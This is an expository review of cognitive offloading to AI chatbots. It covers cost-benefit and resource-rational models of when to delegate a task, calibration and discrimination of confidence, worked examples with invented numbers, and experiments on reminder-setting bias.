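# Cognitive offloading to AI and the decision to delegate a task

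## What cognitive offloading is and how a chatbot differs from earlier aids

Cognitive offloading is the use of an action or an outside aid to reduce the mental work that a task demands. Examples include setting a phone reminder, writing out a long sum on paper, and searching the web for an actor's name. The behaviour is common, but psychologists only recently began to study it as a distinct subject. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as physical action that changes what information a task requires a person to process, so that the task becomes less demanding. Later papers tend to repeat this definition.

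That definition is wide enough to include tilting one's head to read a rotated sign. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, separate actions that change something outside the body, such as writing a note, from those that don't, such as counting on one's fingers. External aids also differ in how much of the work they take over. A reminder stores an intention until the right moment, but the person still has to act on it. Paper stores the carried digits of a sum while the person does the arithmetic. A calculator does the arithmetic as well. Having an aid do all or part of a task instead of doing it oneself is called delegation. Chatbots are conversational programs that run on large language models, which are systems that learn from text to produce text. They extend delegation to drafting letters, summarising reports and recommending which of two jobs to take.

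The usual view is that a person should hand over a task when the time, effort and expected errors of doing it unaided (the internal cost) outweigh those of using the aid (the external cost). *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to reminders. Setting a reminder takes time and effort but raises the chance of remembering. If people set reminders for everything they meant to do, including eating and going to sleep, the time and effort would soon outweigh the benefit.

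This idea can be read as a description of what people do or as a standard for what they ought to do, and it could be right in only one of these senses. Evidence from simple tools gives it some support as a description. According to *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people rely more on memory when extra steps or delays make a tool more laborious to use, though some also have a general tendency to avoid mentally demanding work. Whether that tendency counts against the idea or is just another factor people weigh depends on which factors the idea includes.

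### Metacognition, calibration and discrimination

People decide whether to offload a task before trying either option, so they rely on what they expect each to require. These expectations draw on metacognition, which psychologists usually divide into monitoring (judging one's own thinking) and control (regulating it). Someone who doubts that they will remember to take a parcel to work is monitoring their memory, and they exercise control if they then put the parcel by the front door. In experiments with reminders, people's confidence in their memory helps to predict whether they set one, which suggests that such judgments drive offloading.

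People deciding whether to use an outside aid can misjudge their own abilities or the aid's. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* that comparing the options requires judging both accurately, which they call calibration. A person is calibrated when their expectations match what happens. For example, if they are 75% sure of each answer in a set, 75% of those answers should be right. The term also applies to forecasts of time and effort.

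Discrimination, which much of the literature calls sensitivity or resolution, is a separate skill. It is a person's ability to tell which cases they or the tool will get right and which they will get wrong. A person can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of a student's 100 questions correctly, and the student rates every answer as 80% likely to be right. The rating matches the chatbot's accuracy exactly, but the student can't tell which 20 answers to distrust because all 100 have the same rating.

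Not knowing which of the chatbot's answers are wrong limits the score the student can reach. Suppose the student would get 70 of the 100 questions right alone. If the student knows only the chatbot's average, the best policy is to accept all its answers and score 80. A student who could identify the 20 wrong answers and redo those questions, with the same 70% success rate, would get 14 of them right and score 94. That estimate is generous, since questions the chatbot gets wrong may well be hard for the student too, but each one the student got right would still raise the score above 80.

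Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe the opposite case. Someone gets 60% of a set of general-knowledge questions right, and rates every right answer as 90% likely to be correct and every wrong one as 80% likely. This person is badly overconfident, but their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Their problem is also much easier to fix, because anyone who learned the pattern could read "90" as "right" and "80" as "wrong". No relabelling would help the student, who always uses the same number. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, make the same point about AI systems: engineers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling confidence scores, but improving discrimination usually means changing the system or its training.

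To measure calibration, researchers group judgments by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share that proved right. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. Steyvers and Peters (2025) explain in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the student scores 0.5 and Fleming and Lau's overconfident subject scores 1.

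Discrimination, the ability of an AI's confidence scores to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, is not always useful. In a mathematical model by Li and Steyvers, a person who can only guess should always take the AI's answer, so only the AI's accuracy matters. A person with real skill at the task can use their own answer when the AI is likely to be wrong. Under some conditions, that person makes better final decisions with a less accurate AI whose confidence scores track its errors well than with a more accurate AI whose scores are less informative.

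### What changes with a chatbot

A calculator does arithmetic and a calendar keeps dates, and people learn fairly quickly what each is good for. Yu and colleagues describe language models as having "broader and more variable capabilities than calculators or search engines". A calculator can't draft a eulogy, so its users never have to judge whether it would draft a good one. A chatbot will produce an answer to almost any request, so getting an answer is very weak evidence that it can do the task.

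A chatbot's accuracy is also uneven. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, calls the errors "local" and "opaque", meaning that a model may answer one question well and a similar-looking one confidently but wrongly, and the user does not know in advance where it will fail. Users learn about average quality from benchmarks or friends, but they need to know how reliable the model is on their own task. As a result, they delegate some tasks that the model does unreliably and keep others that it would do reliably.

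Gans also argues that an average taken over the gaps in an AI model's knowledge understates the risk that users face. In Gans's example, a bridge's spans alternate between 2 metres, which are safe, and 8 metres, which are not and which stand for the gaps. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which is safer everywhere, but the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the longer ones. The example assumes that users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge. Someone who mostly brings common tasks, which training data cover densely, would meet fewer gaps than the example implies.

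Current systems perform much better than those of a few years ago, but they are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

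The test shows that a model's success on one question is an imperfect guide to how it will do on a nearly identical one. The error rates reveal little about ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They also don't show that people are more reliable. Volunteers with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores on the full set. The errors were partly predictable, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and a user who knew that could be more careful with pictures.

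Users can have trouble judging a chatbot's answer by reading it, because right and wrong answers tend to be written in the same fluent prose. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* that people treat fluency and coherence as signs of reliability, so their confidence can rise even when the answers are no more reliable. Steyvers and Peters note that language models seldom express uncertainty, possibly because developers tune them to human preferences and people tend to prefer answers without hedges.

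People can also sense their own uncertainty more directly than a chatbot's. Someone who half remembers a date usually feels the doubt, and someone stuck on a puzzle notices being stuck. Yu and colleagues call such signals imperfect but usable, and note that people have no comparable access to a language model's inner workings. Asking the chatbot how sure it is helps only up to a point. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident about its own success, though most models' confidence estimates distinguished likely successes from likely failures better than chance. According to Steyvers and Peters, confidence measures computed from a model's internal probabilities generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words, so some useful information never reaches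 the user.

A chatbot user has to do some work to get an answer and more to use it. Yu and colleagues divide the time that a task takes with a chatbot into writing the request, waiting for the reply, and reading and processing it. In their experiment, which used the older model GPT-4o on fairly simple tasks, the wait averaged only 2.89 seconds, so users spent nearly all of the time writing requests and reading and processing replies. With a slower model, waiting would take up a larger share of the time, but users would still have to read the replies.

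Checking is the part of this cost that varies most. A suggested synonym takes a moment to check. Making sure that a summary of a long report leaves out nothing important requires reading the report, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A user who skips the check saves time but should expect more errors, which also count toward the external cost.

### Consulting, accepting and forming an opinion

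"Relying on AI" can mean at least three different acts, and studies often run them together.

Delegating a task to a chatbot involves two decisions, consulting it and accepting its answer. A person decides whether to consult the chatbot before seeing any answer, based on what they believe about the tool, the task and themselves. Whether they then accept the answer depends on whether they can judge it. How often someone consults a chatbot can easily differ from how readily they accept its answers. A programmer may consult one twenty times a day and discard half of what it produces, while a colleague consults it once a month and uses the result without reading it.

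The difference matters when interpreting experiments. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, participants watched coloured dots and judged which colour was most common, with an AI's answer and confidence score to help them. This kind of design can test how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's, but not whether they would have asked for help or whether asking would have been worth the time.

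The third act is letting the chatbot form one's opinion. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this belief offloading and set three conditions for it. The chatbot's output must be a real cause of the person's adopting the belief, the person must reason or act from it, and the belief must last beyond the conversation and keep guiding what they do. They contrast this with having the chatbot research a question but deciding the answer oneself.

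One of their examples shows how close the two can be. A user asks a chatbot to help word a complaint to a romantic partner, which is ordinary cognitive offloading. But suppose the chatbot also remarks that the partner was inconsiderate. If the user accepts this, starts an argument over it, and from then on makes decisions about the relationship in the belief that the partner does not respect them, the user has also taken on a belief they did not ask for. Their other main example is less convincing. A newcomer to Cambridge shops at an upmarket supermarket because a chatbot suggested it, and gradually becomes identified with a "posh" crowd. That looks more like a habit than a belief, and it is hard to say what the newcomer now believes.

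The definition is also unclear about whether all three conditions are necessary. Guingrich and colleagues first say they are, then grant that a case may already qualify before it meets the third. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how common belief offloading is. But it raises a difficulty for any account in which people delegate by weighing benefits against drawbacks. People can do this before they open a chatbot and again before they use its answer. Guingrich and colleagues allow, however, that belief offloading may happen unintentionally, through the way an answer frames a question or the option it lists first. In those cases, there is no decision for such an account to describe.

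## The cost-benefit model of delegation

The idea that people delegate a task when doing it themselves would cost more belongs to a wider approach in cognitive science, which treats thinking as work that uses up scarce resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out this approach and its mathematics. Classical theories of rational choice assume that a person picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Those theories treat the calculation itself as free, whereas Lieder and Griffiths charge for it. On their account, the best way to reach a decision is whichever method, among those a human brain can carry out, gives the highest value of

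*expected utility of the result − expected cost of the mental resources spent reaching it.*

The cost in this model is an opportunity cost, the value of what else the person could have done with the same time and mental capacity. It depends on how much mental capacity a method uses, for how long, and how valuable that capacity is at the time. Ten minutes of mental arithmetic has a higher opportunity cost on a busy afternoon than on a train journey with nothing else to do.

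In one example, a person who wants to win at least $5 chooses among seven gambles. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. One of those might have been better, but finding out would have taken more effort.

Lieder and Griffiths think people can usually apply a simple rule instead of doing this subtraction in their heads, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most of the problem of finding good methods. They also give a version of the formula for people with limited information, in which the best method depends on what the person has had a chance to learn. By that version, someone who has used only a two-year-old chatbot could follow a sensible policy for that chatbot and still do badly with a current one.

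Resource-rational analysis is mainly a way of building models. A researcher describes the problem that a mental ability solves, proposes a set of mental operations and their costs, works out the best method, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions or stops. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Some of the results they review conflict with the common view that people think too little. In simple judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, people gather more evidence than the best method requires.

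### The soft constraints hypothesis

In *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (2006), Gray, Sims and colleagues had already applied the same reasoning to a choice much like offloading, whether to remember something or look it up. They proposed that people choose whichever mix of the two takes the least time. They contrasted this with the minimum memory hypothesis, which holds that people avoid using memory even when looking things up is slower.

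In one study, participants copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks on a computer screen. A grey box covered the pattern until they moved the mouse onto it. In the last of three experiments, the box opened after a delay of zero to 3.2 seconds, depending on the group. With no delay, participants uncovered the pattern 5.6 times per trial and placed two blocks correctly after the first look. With the longest delay, they uncovered it 2.9 times and placed 3.6 blocks correctly after the first look, which lasted about three times as long as it did with no delay.

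Participants memorised more as looking became slower, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because people with a bias against using memory might also memorise more when looking is slow enough. Gray and colleagues therefore built a computer model that learned to finish the task as fast as possible, given standard estimates of how quickly people move a mouse and forget what they have seen. The model had no built-in bias against using memory, and its behaviour closely matched the participants'. The researchers tuned four of its settings to fit one measure of behaviour, and it then matched three others without further tuning. The comparison was somewhat one-sided because they found no version of the minimum memory hypothesis precise enough to model.

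Participants stood to lose little time by choosing a poor strategy. In the model, the best and worst opening strategies never differed by much more than two seconds, in a trial that took roughly 26 to 40 seconds. People still tended to choose the faster strategies, and adjusted within about ten trials.

Saving time at each step can also waste time overall. In an earlier experiment that Gray and colleagues describe, participants programmed a simulated video recorder. Some had to memorise the details of each show first, while others could look them up at any time. The second group made more errors and needed more attempts, apparently because they relied on half-learned details instead of looking them up. So the hypothesis could be right about how people make small choices and still be a poor standard for how to do the whole task. The hypothesis covers routines that last between a third of a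 second and three seconds, but most exchanges with a chatbot take far longer.

### Gilbert's model of memory and reminders

Gray and colleagues count only time. Gilbert (2024), in *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making*, adds that holding something in memory has a drawback apart from time, because memory has limited capacity and each item takes up room that another could have used. Setting a reminder takes a small physical action, but a person can set a practically unlimited number of them. Gilbert's model weighs the use of memory and the physical effort against the value of remembering to find the best strategy.

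Many findings follow from the cost-benefit model. People set more reminders when they have more to remember, and people with poorer memories set more than others do. They tend to offload high-value items first, because they would lose the most by forgetting those. After offloading an item, people often forget it (the "Google effect"), but they remember other things better because they have freed some capacity. For example, *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes an experiment by Storm and Stone in which people who could save one list of words on a computer had less trouble learning the next. The benefit is smaller when the external store is unreliable, presumably because people then keep the items in memory as well.

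The model also reproduces a less obvious pattern, in which people set reminders for high-value items and use the freed memory for low-value ones. This works well only while the reminders are available. European Scientist's *smartphones improve memory skills* reports a University College London experiment in which participants who lost their reminders remembered the low-value items better than the high-value ones.

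Chiu and Gilbert (2023), in *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, found that people set fewer reminders when setting them took more effort, however much they had to remember. The effect was largest when people had an intermediate amount to remember, which Chiu and Gilbert had not predicted. A cost-benefit model may explain this. People with little to remember hardly need reminders, and people with a lot to remember need them even when they are a nuisance to set. In between, setting reminders and relying on memory are worth about the same, so a little extra effort can change which one people choose.

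Gilbert's model reproduces this result, but the result came before the model, so the match is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been. The model does explain eight different findings with two simple principles. It also suggests that holding something in mind feels like effort, while setting a reminder doesn't, because only the first interferes with other thinking.

The cost-benefit model needs more terms to cover a chatbot. A reminder takes a moment to set and is usually right. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), offloading can reduce memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more. A chatbot takes longer to use, by an amount that depends on the request, and it can introduce errors the person would not have made.

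### The rule for a chatbot

For a chatbot, the cost-benefit rule is to delegate when

*unaided time + unaided effort + (unaided chance of error × cost of an error)*

is greater than

*time with the chatbot + effort with the chatbot + (chance of error with the chatbot × cost of an error).*

The time with the chatbot is the sum of asking, waiting, reading and, unless the user skips it, checking.

All the terms have to be in the same unit, such as seconds. The cost of an error is then the number of seconds the person would give up to avoid it. Someone might give up a minute to avoid a wrong figure in a private note, but could give up several hours to avoid the same error in a tax return. Effort is harder to convert. *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making* (Schulze, Aka and colleagues, 2025) mentions one method from economics, which is to measure how much people will pay to avoid a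 mentally laborious task. This amount can be negative, because some people enjoy mental effort, such as solving Sudoku puzzles, and having nothing to do can be unpleasant. A person who likes writing might pay to keep a writing task, even if a colleague would pay to avoid it.

Time and effort need separate terms in a cost-benefit model because a chatbot can reduce one without reducing the other. Participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment generally found tasks less demanding with a chatbot, even though they didn't finish faster on average.

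For simplicity, the rule treats an error as equally serious whoever made it, although a chatbot's error may be harder to notice, and an employee may find it more embarrassing to explain. It also leaves out effects that appear after the task is finished, such as a gradual loss of skill. A person who cares about these things can include them in the calculation.

### Elapsed time and attention

Adding waiting time to the other terms makes sense if the user does nothing else while waiting. It makes less sense for an agent, a chatbot-like system that carries out a series of steps on its own, because the user may do other work while it runs.

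Suppose someone needs a table of prices from 20 websites. Compiling it by hand would take 30 minutes. Briefing an agent takes 2 minutes, the agent runs for 40, and checking the result takes 8. The job takes 50 minutes with the agent, which is 20 minutes longer than by hand, but it needs only 10 minutes of the user's attention instead of 30. A user with other useful work to do should delegate. A user who needs the table in half an hour should compile it by hand. So should one who would watch the agent the whole time, unless avoiding the effort is worth an extra 20 minutes.

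Lieder and Griffiths's formula handles this well because it penalizes mental resources "used or blocked" by a method rather than time itself. A three-second wait for a chatbot blocks nearly all of the user's attention because it is too short to start anything else, while a 40-minute wait may block almost none. Waiting should therefore be penalized in proportion to the attention it takes up, with a separate penalty for delay if someone needs the result soon. Switching between tasks also takes effort, so a wait of a minute or two is often too short to use, though long enough to be annoying.

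### A worked example

Suppose a person wants to know the last date they can cancel a contract. Finding it in the contract takes 60 seconds, and they get it wrong 2% of the time. Asking a chatbot, waiting and reading the answer takes 48 seconds, and the answer is wrong 10% of the time. Checking the answer against the contract takes another 15 seconds and brings the error rate down to 2%. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out effort for simplicity.

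| Option | Time | Chance of error | Total if an error costs 100 s | Total if an error costs 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 s | 2% | 62 s | 66 s |
| Chatbot, unchecked | 48 s | 10% | 58 s | 78 s |
| Chatbot, checked | 63 s | 2% | 65 s | 69 s |

The person should accept the chatbot's answer without checking it if an error would lose them 100 seconds, but read the contract themselves if an error would lose them 300. The two options are equal at 150 seconds, where the chatbot's extra errors add, on average, the same 12 seconds that it saves. Asking and then checking is never the best option here, because it has the same error rate as working unaided and takes three seconds longer. Counting effort could easily change that. If an error would lose them 300 seconds, a person who would give up more than three seconds to avoid searching the contract should ask the chatbot and check its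 answer, as long as checking takes little effort.

Suppose the user wrongly thinks that the chatbot takes 20 seconds, but is right about everything else. When an error adds 300 seconds, they expect an unchecked answer to take 50 seconds on average, compared with 66 for doing the task themselves. If they don't think of checking, they delegate and spend 78 seconds on average, 12 more than if they had done the task themselves.

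A user with the same false belief who thinks of checking would lose much less time. They would expect a checked answer to take 41 seconds and choose it, but it would take 69, only three more than the best option. The chatbot takes the same time to answer whether or not the user checks, so a mistake about its speed doesn't affect the decision to check. Checking adds 15 seconds and lowers the chance of an error by eight percentage points, so it is worthwhile whenever an error would add more than 187.5 seconds.

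The totals are averages, and a user's experience can be quite different. Someone who delegates without checking spends 48 seconds on each task and, in one case out of ten, loses another five minutes to an error. About 35% of such users would get through their first ten tasks without an error, and they could reasonably conclude that the chatbot was saving them 12 seconds each time.

### What calibration requires

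*A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* presents a model in which people's use of information they have saved on a computer depends on how much they believe it will improve their performance. The rule for chatbots also relies on beliefs, not all of which have to be accurate.

In this model, the choice to delegate depends only on the difference between how long people think a task will take them and how long they think it will take with a chatbot. Someone who underestimates both times by 20 seconds will make the same choice as someone who estimates both correctly. Evidence that people misjudge how long a chatbot takes therefore doesn't show that they choose badly, because they may misjudge their own time by the same amount. If they judge their own time well and the chatbot's poorly, the whole error goes into the difference and can lead to a bad choice.

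A false belief about the difference harms the user only if it changes their choice. In the example, when an error loses the user 300 seconds and they don't think of checking, unchecked delegation looks better than doing the task unaided if they think the chatbot takes less than 36 seconds. A user who guesses 40 is wrong but still does the task unaided, as they should. When an error loses the user only 100 seconds, even one who guesses 20 is no worse off, because delegating without checking is the right choice anyway.

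When a false belief reverses the choice, the user loses the true difference between the options, however wrong the belief was. A user who guesses 35 seconds and one who guesses 20 both lose 12 seconds. A mistake about the difference reverses the choice only if it is larger than the difference itself, so the loss can never be larger than the mistake.

Choosing the wrong option loses little time when the two options are nearly equal. If a mistake in the task adds 160 seconds, the total is 63.2 seconds for working unaided and 64 seconds for delegating without checking, so the wrong choice loses less than a second. When the options are far apart, a wrong choice loses more time but is also less likely.

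The average time lost to wrong choices is greatest when the true difference in time between the two options is moderate. Suppose a person's estimates of the difference are normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. If the true difference is 1 second, they choose wrongly 46% of the time and lose about half a second on average. If it is 30 seconds, they choose wrongly about once in 700 cases and lose 0.04 seconds on average. The average loss peaks at 1.7 seconds, when the true difference is about 7.5 seconds.

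Random misjudgments like these do little harm, but a consistent bias is worse. Someone who always thinks the chatbot is 28 seconds faster than it is will make the same wrong choice every time the same task comes up. If each wrong choice loses 12 seconds, 50 such tasks a day lose ten minutes.

For small tasks, users mainly need to know how long the chatbot takes, and for important ones, how often it is wrong. Suppose a user underestimates the chatbot's error rate by five percentage points. If an error wastes 100 seconds, their estimate of the total time is off by 5 seconds, which is less than many people's uncertainty about how long the exchange will take. If an error wastes an hour, the estimate is off by three minutes.

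The time saved by delegating also depends on discrimination, the user's ability to tell which tasks the chatbot is more likely to get wrong. Suppose the chatbot's 10% error rate is an average of 1% on half of the tasks and 19% on the other half, while the person's own error rate is 2% on both. If an error adds 100 seconds, a user who knows only the average should delegate everything, for an average total of 58 seconds per task. A user who can tell the two kinds of task apart should delegate the first kind and do the second unaided, for an average of 55.5 seconds. If an error adds 300 seconds, the user who knows only the average should do everything unaided, averaging 66 seconds, while the user who can tell the tasks apart averages 58.5. Discrimination therefore saves 2.5 seconds per task in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

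These results also help to distinguish using the model to describe how people choose from using it to judge their choices. The user who loses 12 seconds fits the description, because they compare the costs as they see them and pick the lower. Their choice is wrong given the true costs, but it may be the best they could have made under Lieder and Griffiths's version of the model for people with limited information. That depends partly on whether they have used the chatbot enough to know how long it takes.

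### Can the model explain any choice?

A critic might say that this model can never be proven wrong, because a defender can make any choice look rational by adding a hidden cost or benefit. If the user delegates and loses 12 seconds, the defender can say that avoiding the effort was worth more to them than the time. If the user works unaided when delegating would have taken less time or effort, the defender can say that they enjoy the work.

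Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus make a general version of this objection in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They argue that the claim that the mind does its best within its limits becomes meaningless when taken to its extreme, because the brain's structure constrains everything it does. They also point to cases where the effort saved seems far too small to justify the risk, such as parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord and people who die while taking selfies.

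Lieder and Griffiths reply that they never set out to prove that people are rational, and that a few bad outcomes can't refute a claim about how well a method works on average. This is fair, but it also makes their position harder to test. More usefully, they say that researchers should base the costs they assume on evidence, or test them. Gray and colleagues largely did this, taking most of the costs in their model from earlier measurements of memory and movement. Lieder and Griffiths also agree with other commentators that there is currently no principled way to decide which limits to assume.

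Experiments that fix the payoffs are a better test of whether people choose well. Researchers can pay participants a set number of points for each item they remember, and fewer if they use reminders, then measure their accuracy with and without reminders. From this they can calculate which choice earns more. Because the experiment sets the penalty for errors, a bad choice can't be explained away by assuming a different penalty.

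Such experiments still don't put a value on effort, and their results have other possible explanations. Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022) point out in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* that a reminder gives a nearly certain result while relying on memory is risky, so people who use too many reminders may just dislike risk. For example, people typically prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. Schulze and colleagues raise a similar problem with research on effort, where people who seem to be avoiding mental work may really be avoiding mistakes.

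Fixed payoffs show how large the hidden cost of using memory would have to be. If a participant gives up two points per item to avoid using memory, a defender of the cost-benefit model has to say that avoiding it is worth at least two points. The participant should then switch to memory if it earns three points more, and should give up a similar number of points to avoid other equally tiring tasks. If the defender needs a different value for every experiment, the model doesn't explain much.

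Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* that finding gaps between ideal and actual behaviour is a good reason to build ideal models, because systematic gaps can lead researchers to mental limits they did not know about. This seems right, provided that researchers then look for separate evidence of the limit, because without it, proposing a limit explains the gap no better than proposing a hidden cost.

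The objection matters less for the model as a standard, because a person deciding what to do should count any real cost, whether or not a psychologist can measure it. In another of the commentaries, the philosopher Matteo Colombo raises a different objection, asking what gives the standard its authority and how far people can fall short of the best method before they count as irrational. Lieder and Griffiths answer that the authority comes from expected utility theory, and that any verdict should be relative to a person's own goals, abilities and surroundings. They don't give a cut-off for irrationality, but they suggest that modelling how people choose between methods could help to supply one.

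Under the cost-benefit model, delegating the same essay can be a mistake for one person and not for another. Someone who dislikes writing and doesn't want to improve may be right to delegate it. A student who wants to learn to write probably isn't, because the lost practice is one of the costs.

### The cost of deciding

Comparing the options also takes time. In the example, delegating saves four seconds when an error loses the user 100 seconds, so a user who spends five seconds deciding would have done better to start reading the contract. Schulze and colleagues call the cost of choosing a method a metacognitive cost, and say that research on resource rationality has "largely overlooked" it. The comparison could also lead to a regress, because if the user should weigh up whether to delegate, perhaps they should first weigh up whether making that comparison is worthwhile.

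Lieder and Griffiths agree that nobody could make this trade-off perfectly every time, since choosing the best way to decide is even harder than making the best decision. On their account, a resource-rational person uses rules of thumb that work well on average, and will sometimes be too hasty and sometimes think for too long. *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* models one way to avoid endlessly deciding how to decide. A person forms a quick, automatic impression of the options and uses it to judge how difficult and important the choice is before deciding how much thought to give it. A chatbot user might similarly pause only over requests that feel important.

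A default can therefore be rational even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose that an error would lose the user 100 seconds in 90% of tasks and 300 seconds in the other 10%. Compared with always working unaided, always delegating without checking saves 4 seconds on each task in the first group and loses 12 on each task in the second, for an average saving of 2.4 seconds. Choosing the better of these two options each time would save an average of 3.6 seconds, so thinking about each task is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.2 seconds on average. Few people can weigh up a decision that fast. Schulze and colleagues note that habits also reduce the effort of repeated decisions, so the default gets easier to follow over time.

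A general defense of defaults doesn't show that people have good ones. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for chatbots, so people must learn their habits from experience or copy them from others. Gray and colleagues' participants learned a good strategy in about ten trials, but the costs they faced never changed and they found out about mistakes immediately, whereas chatbot users may discover a mistake much later or never.

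Some people never compare delegating a task with doing it themselves. Schulze and colleagues use the term "entry costs" for whatever stops a person from treating something as a decision at all, as when people don't claim a tax exemption because the process looks too daunting. Someone who has never thought of giving a task to a chatbot hasn't weighed the two options, so the model doesn't describe their behavior, although it can still be used to show what they are missing.

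A good default can also become a bad one when the tasks change. The user who always delegates without checking does better than someone who always works unaided only while fewer than a quarter of the tasks are high-stakes. If that share rises to half, perhaps because the user has been promoted, the same habit loses an average of four seconds per task. Because the chatbot hasn't changed, the user has no obvious reason to reconsider.

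The tool can change too. If a new version of the chatbot still takes 48 seconds but is wrong only 2% of the time, and each error loses the user 300 seconds, delegating without checking takes 54 seconds on average, compared with 66 for working unaided. A user who sensibly gave up on the old version for important tasks now loses an average of 12 seconds on each one. They are unlikely to notice, because without using the tool they get no new evidence about how good it is. Trying it again occasionally would help, but one correct answer is very weak evidence that a chatbot is right 98% of the time rather than 90%.

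## Experiments with reminders and other simple aids

A researcher has to know what the best choice would have been to say that someone offloads too much or too little. *Optimal Use of Reminders* (Gilbert, Bird and colleagues, 2020) introduced a memory game that lets researchers work this out for each player, and later studies have used it repeatedly.

### The optimal reminders task

Engeler and Gilbert (2020) describe the game in detail in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*. Six yellow numbered circles appear in a box on a screen. The player drags them to the bottom edge in order, starting with 1, and a new circle replaces each one that leaves, so 7 appears once 1 has gone. A round has 25 circles, and ten of them are special. A special circle is blue, orange or pink when it appears but fades to yellow after two seconds. The player must drag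 it to the edge of the matching colour, but only when its turn comes. If 7 appears in blue, the player must drag away 2 to 6 first and then remember that 7 goes to the blue edge.

The player can rely on memory, or drag the 7 next to the blue edge as soon as it appears and leave it there until its turn. Its position then acts as a reminder.

Before some rounds, the player chooses between the two methods. Each special circle that ends up in the right place earns 10 points if the player used memory, but only 1 to 9 points if they used reminders, depending on the round. In other rounds the player has no choice. The program either locks every circle except the next one, which rules out reminders, or makes the player move each special circle before going on. These forced rounds measure how accurate the player is with each method.

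With memory, a special circle earns 10 points times the player's unaided accuracy, on average. With reminders, it earns the points on offer times their aided accuracy. The two are equal when the offer is at the

*optimal indifference point = 10 × unaided accuracy ÷ aided accuracy.*

A player who gets 60% right from memory and 100% right with reminders has an optimal indifference point of 6. They should use reminders when offered 7 points and rely on memory when offered 5. Researchers fit a curve to the player's choices to estimate the offer at which the player actually switches. The reminder bias is the optimal indifference point minus the actual one, so a player who switches at 4.5 instead of 6 has a bias of 1.5. A positive bias means the player uses reminders too often, and a negative bias means they don't use them often enough.

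Because the standard depends on the player's own accuracy, the same choices can be too cautious for someone with a good memory and too bold for someone with a poor one. The standard is based only on points, so a player who gives up a few points to avoid the strain of remembering also counts as biased.

A moderate bias loses very little. Suppose the player in the example gets one offer of each value from 2 to 9. With the best choices, they would earn 54 points on average, counting one special circle per offer. If they switch to reminders at 4.5, they wrongly accept them at 5 points and lose 1 point, or about 2%. If they switch at 2.5, they also accept them at 3 and 4 points and lose 6 points in total, or 11%.

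### A bias towards reminders

In all three experiments, Gilbert and colleagues found that participants used reminders more than they should have, even when they could earn money by choosing well. The bias was stable over time, and people who underestimated their own memory tended to be more biased. A later study of 600 people, *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, found a smaller average bias of 0.52 points. Its participants underestimated their accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

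People can set many reminders without being biased towards them. Gilbert and colleagues' 2022 review of this research describes an experiment by Tsai and colleagues in which older adults remembered less than younger adults and set more reminders. The older adults needed the extra reminders, so they had no significant bias. They also weren't underconfident, whereas the younger adults were both underconfident and biased.

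The bias disappeared in one of the 2020 experiments, when participants received advice before each choice about which method was likely to earn more. It's less clear why the advice worked, because it spared participants the self-assessment and arithmetic, but some may also have taken it as an instruction. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that people knowingly give up points to avoid effort, since advice doesn't make remembering any easier.

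### Underconfidence or effort

Underconfidence could explain the bias by itself. Someone who would remember 60% of the special circles but expects to remember only 40% will switch to reminders at 4 points instead of 6, which is the right choice given what they believe.

In another of the 2020 experiments, Gilbert and colleagues tested this explanation by changing people's confidence. Some participants had easy practice rounds and others had hard ones. Feedback described the same performance either warmly ("Well done – excellent work!") or coolly ("Room for improvement"). According to a review by Gilbert and colleagues, neither change affected how much people remembered, but those who became more confident relied less on reminders. This is good evidence that confidence affects the choice, but it can't be the only influence. Participants who had both easy practice and warm feedback still used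 too many reminders, even though they became overconfident, which should have led them to use too few.

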